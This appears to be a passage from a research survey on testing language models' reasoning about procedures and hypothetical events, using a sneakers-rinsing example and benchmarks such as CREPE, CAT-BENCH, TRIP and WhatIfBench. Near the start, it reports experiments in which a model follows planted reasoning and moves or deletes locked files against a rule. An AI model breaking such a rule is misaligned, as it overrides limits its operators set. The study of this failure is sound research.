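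A model that fails to follow an edit may have ignored it, or may have made a mistake in working out what followed. To check this, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that calculated the answer from the intermediate steps the model passed to it. The gap between following the original steps and following the edits mostly fell below .03. But this task was much easier, since the model only had to copy the edited steps into the tool. Telling Qwen3 8B that someone might have edited the steps, and that it should trust them, made no difference on code.

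These models had their built-in reasoning switched off, but Mouseli and Moayedi edited the reasoning of models trained to think before acting. When they changed only the sentences about whether a file was locked, the model's next command changed in only one pair of cases. When they replaced all of the reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, and in none when it kept its own reasoning. The model seems to have followed the conclusion and plan in the text more than the stated fact behind them.

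Giving these models the correct state also wasn't enough to make them act on it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file. A correct table of all the locks, placed just before the command, reduced this to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. The reasoning must have added something beyond the state, probably the link from "this file is locked" to "leave it alone", which corresponds to the second hop in the sneakers example.

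### The edit on the sneakers

Suppose a model judges the rinse and writes: "The sneakers are now wet. Wearing wet shoes makes feet wet. So the event is more likely." The test has four steps:

1. Change the first sentence to "The sneakers are still dry."
2. Delete everything after it. Otherwise the model can simply copy the old conclusion, as the file experiment suggests it would.
3. Let the model continue from there and record its label.
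4. Compare this with the label that follows from the edited state. The sneakers were dry before the rinse and are dry after it, so that label is "equally likely".

If the model still answers "more likely", it may have relied on the word "rinse", or it may have sensibly rejected a state that contradicts the step. A better item has a step that leaves the state open, so that neither version contradicts the procedure. An hour next to a radiator that may or may not be warm would do:

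| Step | State in the reasoning | Label that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rinse | The sneakers are now wet. | more likely |
| Rinse | The sneakers are still dry. | equally likely |
| Leave by the radiator for an hour | The sneakers are now dry. | less likely |
| Leave by the radiator for an hour | The sneakers are as wet as before. | equally likely |

"Still damp" would be a poor choice for the last row, because damp shoes are drier than soaked ones, so "less likely" would be a fair answer.

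Some answers will change just because the text has changed, so the test should also include edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing the colour of the sneakers. If the answer switches to the required label in 70 of 100 cases after wetness edits and in 8 of 100 after colour edits, about 62 percentage points of the effect come from the information about wetness.

If a model's answer changes to fit an edited intermediate state, the model can use a written state, but it may not need one. Deleting the sentence that gives the state and asking for an immediate answer tests whether it does. If the model still gets the label right, it can reach the answer without the written state, though it may or may not be working out the state internally.

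The edit is hardest to make on closed models because their developers often protect the reasoning against changes, as Han and colleagues note. When the researchers put the planted argument in an ordinary message instead, models often treated it as something the user had said. Testers can also have the model write the states in its visible answer, although it may treat that text differently from its private reasoning.

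### From boxes to hypothetical events

These methods would work on hypothetical events, but none of the experiments above tested such events. The findings about running records come from experiments on boxes, stories and files, and there are two reasons they might not hold for recipes.

In the boxes task, the question always comes last, so the model can't know in advance which box matters. The code prompt that Zhang and colleagues used for CREPE instead gives the event being asked about before the steps, so a model asked about wet feet could track wetness from the start. Running each item in both orders, with a probe for wetness after every step, would show whether it does.

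The other is that a model can find a peach by looking back through the text, but it can't find an unstated effect that way, such as the sneakers getting wet in "rinse the sneakers". The lock experiment is the closest equivalent, but switching a lock follows a fixed rule, while inferring that rinsed sneakers are wet requires everyday knowledge.

To test whether the model relies on wetness when it judges the sneakers, a researcher could train a probe to detect wetness in examples about towels in the rain, dogs in puddles and dishes under a tap, then erase the information the probe uses. Because these examples never mention rinsing or shoes, the edit would be less likely to remove information about those words by accident. If the model relies on wetness, it should become less confident that feet would get wet while still judging correctly that the laces are off. The probe should also clearly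 outperform one trained on the unprocessed words. If it doesn't, the language model may have contributed nothing, as in Liu's control.

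## Telling sound inference from lucky or broken answers

Researchers can often find where a model's reasoning went wrong, or expose a lucky answer, without looking inside the model. For example, they can give the model the correct result of every earlier stage and test only the next stage, so that earlier mistakes don't carry over.

### Supplying the right answer at each stage

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, applied this method to seven models and eleven existing datasets of text, images, mathematics and code. They divided reasoning about a changed premise into four stages, which would look like this for the sneakers:

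| Stage | What the model has to produce | For the sneakers |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | the cause, background conditions, intermediate state and outcome | rinsing, the shoes' material, wetness, wet feet |
| Graph | the arrows between them | rinsing → wetness → wet feet |
| Intervention | what the question changes | suppose nobody rinses |
| Outcome | the new intermediate state and outcome | the sneakers stay dry, and so do the feet |

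The models did well on the middle two stages. Their F1 for drawing the graph was mostly above 90%, and they usually identified what the question changed. The first and last stages revealed larger differences. On CRASS, a set of 274 what-if questions in plain text, three of the models scored as follows:

| F1 on CRASS (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 92.3 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
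| Intermediate state | 87.4 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Outcome | 91.7 | 81.6 | 87.4 |
| Intermediate state after the change | 92.1 | 81.7 | 70.1 |
| Outcome after the change | 88.0 | 75.2 | 63.5 |

Llama 4 Scout was better than Gemini at identifying the intermediate state and outcome in the original situation, but about 12 points worse at working out the new outcome. A single score for the whole task would have shown only that Gemini was ahead. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout both found a set of programming items harder, scoring 69.4 and 39.2 respectively for the new outcome.

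The high scores for the graph are weak evidence of causal understanding. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the graphs follow a standard template, so a model that already has the variables can draw the arrows by rule. The last stage still combines both hops, because the models had to infer the new intermediate state as well as the new outcome. Supplying that state too, as the CREPE experiments did with gold states, would show whether models fail at the second hop even when they don't have to infer the first.

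Some of the errors may also be reasonable answers. In one item, a marathon runner collapses, and the expected intermediate state is dehydration. One prompting method led models to answer "overexertion" instead, which counted as a mistake although the text doesn't rule that answer out.

### Premises that contradict everyday knowledge

If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? A model has to set aside one fact it knows, that Paris is in France, and keep another, that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use this question to introduce the problem. They then gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a causal premise and asked yes-or-no questions about what causes what, where guessing gets 50%:

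| The premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| repeats what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | near 50% |
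| is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, and almost perfect for GPT-5 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy with new information to about 90%, but it barely helped with contradictions.

Comparing the four rows is useful because their questions have a similar form, but they differ in other ways. A larger desert, for example, doesn't obviously mean more cacti, so a model could accept the strange premise and still reasonably answer "no".

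*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) controlled the logical form more tightly. Its program takes nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and builds arguments whose conclusions are true or false in the real world. Both kinds of argument can be valid. For example, if all felines are cats and all cats are Siamese, it follows that all felines are Siamese, even though that is false. Across this test and five others, eleven models averaged 72% when the material agreed with their prior knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, although they were instructed to reason from the premises alone.

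The reported gap was measured on valid arguments, where a model loses marks by rejecting unbelievable conclusions. The same habit would gain marks on invalid arguments, so a score that combined both kinds could hide it. The gap didn't grow with the number of reasoning steps, which suggests that the models weren't simply losing track of longer arguments. It was small for simple "if A then B" arguments and exceeded 30 points for some that involved negation. Asking models first whether the conclusion was believable, and only then whether it followed, reduced the average gap to 7 points.

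A surprising event can cause similar trouble without breaking any law of nature. In *Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025), some questions describe an event, add a sudden second event that changes the usual course, and ask for the long-term result, with the usual result among the wrong options. Sixteen models scored between 24% and 34% on these questions, compared with 68% to 84% when nothing unexpected happened. GPT-4o-mini wrote the items, and the people who checked them could see the intended causal chain, so their 92% accuracy doesn't show that the questions are clear without it. Even so, including the usual result as an option is a good way to test whether a model's answer accounts for the surprise.

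### Causes read off the order of the story

A procedure normally lists its steps in the order they happen, so a model can often find causes by assuming that events mentioned earlier cause those mentioned later. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested for this shortcut in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* by telling the same chain of events forwards and backwards. In one backwards story, a charity fundraiser is possible because of a successful wine tasting, which takes place because an art exhibition attracted a sophisticated audience. Every link is explicit in the text. In a sample of 100 stories, researchers who hadn't seen the intended order recovered it 98% of the time.

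GPT-4o did very well on stories told forwards and worse on those told backwards, especially long ones. It tended to treat the event mentioned first as the cause. Step-by-step reasoning and solved examples made little difference.

Yamin and colleagues then asked the model to write out the whole causal graph, and they read the answers from it themselves. This removed the difference between the two directions. But when they gave the model its own graph along with the story and asked the question again, the improvement disappeared. As with the table of locked files, putting the right intermediate information in the prompt was not enough to make the model use it.

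The graph also helped when a story conflicted with everyday knowledge. Using chains from a database of causal claims, the researchers picked out pairs of events that the model itself considered an unusual cause and effect. Accuracy was:

| | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Read from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written sentences, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written sentences, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
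| Sentences from real sources, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from real sources, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The model could evidently find the order of events in the text. However, reading an answer from the graph requires only the order of two events, while answering the direct question requires judging whether one causes the other, perhaps through a long chain such as the one from the erosion of a stream bank to higher prices. The model may answer "no" there because it treats the influence as unlikely to carry through the whole chain, rather than because it failed to use the story.

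The same control is easy to apply to a procedure. "Before you rinse the sneakers, remove the laces" mentions the rinse first, but the laces still come off before the rinse. If a model's labels change with this wording, the model is relying on the order in which the text mentions the steps.

### Which steps depend on which

A model that treats every earlier step as a condition for every later one will predict effects that don't exist in a test like CREPE, because most steps don't affect most events. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examined this tendency with 2,840 questions about 57 recipes. Each question asks whether one step must happen before or after another, and for half of them the answer is no. For example, a cake must go into the oven before it can cool, but the cook can whip the cream for a separate filling at any point before assembly.

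When asked only for an answer, GPT-4o recognised 92% of the real dependencies but only 19% of the cases where the order didn't matter. Its average F1 over the two classes was .49, which rose to .70 when it was asked to answer and then explain, and to .60 when it was asked to reason first. An explanation that follows the answer can't have influenced it, so the improvement must come from the change in the prompt. People rated GPT-4o's explanations 3.84 out of 5 on average, although more than a quarter of its answers on the full test were wrong, so a convincing explanation was poor evidence of a correct answer.

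The researchers also checked whether models gave the same answer to "Must step 8 happen before step 10?" and "Must step 10 happen after step 8?", which mean the same thing. A biased model can do well on this check by accident. If a model is right about a type of pair with probability r, and answers the two questions independently, it agrees with itself with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

Averaging this over dependent and independent pairs gives a baseline for each model:

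| Model | Right on dependent pairs | Right on independent pairs | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .92 | .19 | .77 | .80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .76 | .46 | .57 | .45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with explanations | .93 | .54 | .69 | .80 |

GPT-4o's tendency to answer "yes" could account for nearly all of its apparently good consistency. Claude's answers were less consistent than the baseline, which suggests that the choice of "before" or "after" affected them. Gemini's consistency is better evidence of a stable judgement.

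A second control swaps two independent steps in the recipe and repeats the question with the same step numbers. The correct answer is "no" both times, but GPT-4o gave the same answer both times in only 48% of cases. However, a model that always treats later steps as dependent on earlier ones would answer "yes" both times and get a perfect consistency score. Llama 3 8B, one of the least accurate models, had the best score on this check, at 84%. Scoring the answers after the swap for correctness as well as consistency would avoid the problem.

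*MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026) used a better version of the swap to test models on 300 illustrated Italian recipes. Each model saw every pair of steps in both orders, so the correct answer for a dependent pair changed from "before" to "after". A model that always chose "before" would fail half of the questions about dependent pairs. In the main format, the model also had to answer "yes" to exactly one of three questions: whether the first step must come before the second, must come after it, or can happen in parallel. The best of the six models, which included GPT-5.1, reached 69% accuracy.

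Lal and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations for wrong answers. In 40% of them, the model missed a dependency that ran through an intermediate step. For example, cooling a cake depends on mixing its ingredients because the baking comes in between. In another 20% it overlooked an effect of the earlier step, and in 18% it overlooked something the later step required. Graders also have to watch for the order shortcut. The marking rules in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) allow at most 0.25 out of 1 for an explanation that mentions only that one step follows another.

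### Right verdicts with the wrong states

Ann unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil, opens a book and then hears the telephone ring. This story is implausible because the telephone needs power to ring, and Ann has unplugged it. Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics*, built a dataset called TRIP from such stories, each paired with a plausible version that differs in one sentence. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding* that the state after one sentence need not match the state the next requires, and such a mismatch makes a story implausible.

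TRIP has three scores, each stricter than the last:

1. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the plausible story.
2. Consistency also requires it to find the two sentences that conflict.
3. Verifiability also requires the correct physical states behind the conflict, such as the telephone losing power and then needing it.

On the test set, a system built on the language model RoBERTa had an accuracy of 72.9%, a consistency of 19.1% and a verifiability of 9.1%. The breakdown on the validation set shows more clearly where its reasoning failed:

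| Verdict | Conflicting sentences | Physical states | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 10.6% |
| right | right | wrong | 11.8% |
| right | wrong | right | 19.9% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 31.4% |
| wrong | – | – | 26.4% |

Only about one in seven correct verdicts had full support. In the third row, the system had the right states but didn't detect that they conflicted. A model makes a similar error when it infers that the sneakers are wet but doesn't connect this with wet feet.

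The system's method partly explains its unsupported verdicts. It added up its scores for conflict across each story and chose the story with the lower total, so a slight difference was enough to decide the verdict even if the system never identified a definite conflict. The verifiability score is also strict, because one wrong state among those the system reports for the two sentences makes the whole answer fail.

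Training on the final verdict made the problem worse. BERT trained with the verdict reached 78.3% accuracy on the validation set but only 2.8% consistency. Without it, accuracy fell to 73.9% and consistency rose to 28.0%. RoBERTa trained on the verdict alone reached 97% accuracy but gave no reasons that could be checked. These systems are much weaker than current models, but the three scores work for any model that can name a sentence and a state. To be scored this way on CREPE, a model would have to give the label, the step responsible and the state that changed.

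### Scoring a written explanation

Specifying the correct states in advance is harder when a question has many reasonable answers. *The Illusion of What If* introduces WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. The benchmark scores each explanation in two ways and averages the scores.

For the process score, GPT-5.4 turns the answer into a graph of claims, with arrows for the causal links between them. It then checks each link against the answer:

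process score = supported causal links / all causal links

A link counts as supported if the answer clearly states both claims and the connection between them. The second score, the rubric score, is based on a list of requirements for each question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

The process score therefore measures how explicitly an answer sets out its reasoning, and gives little evidence of whether the reasoning is true. A model could get a perfect process score for writing, "Rinsing dries the sneakers. Because they are dry, wearing them keeps feet dry," because every link is explicit, and only the rubric could catch the mistake.

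GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 64.62 overall (65.94 for process and 63.31 on the rubric). Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11. But all six scored between 89% and 93% on a set of what-if questions with short fixed answers. The models evidently give the expected short answer far more reliably than they write a full explanation, although the questions in the two tests also differ.

Among weak answers, meaning those that scored below 60, the most common failure for every model was a causal gap, which is a missing or unsupported link. Gaps appeared in 49.3% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70.3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Only 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers drifted from the premise, compared with 30% to 39% for the other models. Gaps were so common partly because of the method. Unsupported links lower the process score, a low score makes an answer count as weak, and the researchers assigned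 failure types using the same scores and the judge's comments.

The judge is also strict. Its instructions are to reject a link by default, and the models' average process scores ranged from 54 to 66. Yet three people who audited the graphs considered 93% to 95% of the causal relations valid. They may have seen easier answers or used a looser standard. Either way, a process score of 60 doesn't mean that 40% of the reasoning is broken.

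Comparisons between models are more reliable. The overall scores correlated at .83 with human scores, compared with .94 between people. GPT-5.4 might score a model from its own company too highly, so the researchers repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5 and got the same ranking, with GPT-5.5 at 65.06. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but this check can't rule out errors that both judges share, such as scoring confident prose too highly. An answer that only restated the question scored 6, so rewording alone gets almost no credit.

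### Variants of the sneakers item

For a short procedure, a set of small changes can reveal most of these failures without a model as judge. The original item starts with dry sneakers, and the steps are to remove the laces and then rinse. Each variant changes one thing:

| Variant | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | The rinse makes wet feet more likely. |
| Procedure removed | The model sees only the event and the three labels. | There is no way to tell. |
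| State reversed | The sneakers start out soaked from the rain. | The rinse leaves wet feet equally likely. |
| Irrelevant step added | "Water the houseplants" comes before the rinse. | Watering leaves wet feet equally likely. |
| State asked directly | The question is whether the sneakers are wet after the rinse. | Yes. |
| Surprising premise | The sneakers start out soaked, and the tap's liquid dries whatever it touches. | The rinse makes wet feet less likely. |

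The item with the surprising premise is paired with the soaked sneakers item because the two differ only in the tap. Each of the three labels is correct for at least one variant, so a model can't pass by always giving the same label. The houseplants item is designed to catch a model that reacts to the word "water".

Testing a model without the procedure is informative only over many items. If a model that must choose a label does better than the best blind guess, the wording of the events reveals some of the answers, as it did when BERT answered WIQA's questions without the paragraphs.

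The pattern of answers to the other five points to the likely fault:

| Original | State asked | Soaked start | Houseplants | Strange tap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | right | The labels follow the state of the sneakers. |
| right | right | wrong | right | wrong | The model links "rinse" with wet feet, whatever the starting state. |
| right | right | wrong | wrong ("less likely") | right | The model reports how likely wet feet are, instead of how the step changes this. |
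| right | right | right | wrong ("more likely") | right | Any mention of water raises an alarm. |
| right | right | right | right | wrong | Everyday knowledge overrides the premise. |
| right | wrong | any | any | any | The correct label was luck or came from a shortcut. |
| wrong | right | any | any | any | The model knows the state but doesn't connect it with the event. |
| wrong | wrong | any | any | any | The model hasn't worked out what the rinse does. |

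The third row shows a model that tracks the states correctly but answers how likely wet feet are instead of how each step changes that likelihood. It answers "more likely" for the rinse because feet are likely to get wet in soaked sneakers, and "less likely" for watering the plants because the sneakers are dry. This misreading of the question is easy to mistake for poor tracking, but clearer instructions might fix it.

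Asking whether the sneakers are wet or dry in the strange-tap version as well would show which inference fails. If the model answers that they are still wet, it has failed to infer their state from the premise. If it answers that they are dry but doesn't choose "less likely", it has failed to infer the event's likelihood from their state.

A model that guesses blindly has a one-in-three chance of getting the original right, but only a 1-in-162 chance of getting all five answers right. One fully correct set is weak evidence about a model's general ability, so a tester should write sets for many procedures and count how often each pattern occurs. Each variant needs a separate conversation, because a model that sees them together can infer what the test measures. Since a model could answer every variant correctly by learning which combinations of words go with which labels, the strongest claims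 also require the edits to states and activations described earlier.

### Why the items should be new

A recent model may label a published CREPE item correctly from memory. The variants offer some protection, because a remembered "more likely" is wrong when the sneakers start out soaked. But a model that associates "rinse" with wet feet makes the same mistake. Testing variants of both published and new procedures helps to tell these two causes apart, since word association should cause similar errors on both, while memory can only affect the published ones.

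A drop in score from published to new items could also mean that the new items are harder. Human scores on both sets are the better check for this. If people score .87 on both while a model scores .92 on the published set and .78 on the new one, difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the drop. A model older than the benchmark could also serve as a control, but T5 and T0 are poor choices because they scored about as well as blind guessing on CREPE and would score badly on new items however easy those were.

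The program that Joishy and colleagues built can easily generate new arguments for every test by inserting different categories into templates, but a model could learn the templates. Models may also have memorized answers to open questions, since those in WhatIfBench come from public websites such as Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, where people have already discussed possible answers. New procedures written by hand avoid both problems for a while, provided the writers keep the labels offline and replace the items after sending them to a company's model.

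CREPE's labelling mistakes can also help detect memorisation, because sound inference wouldn't lead to a wrong label like the one for hugging a dog after drying it. A model that reproduces these labels more often than it makes similar mistakes on new items was probably trained on the answers.
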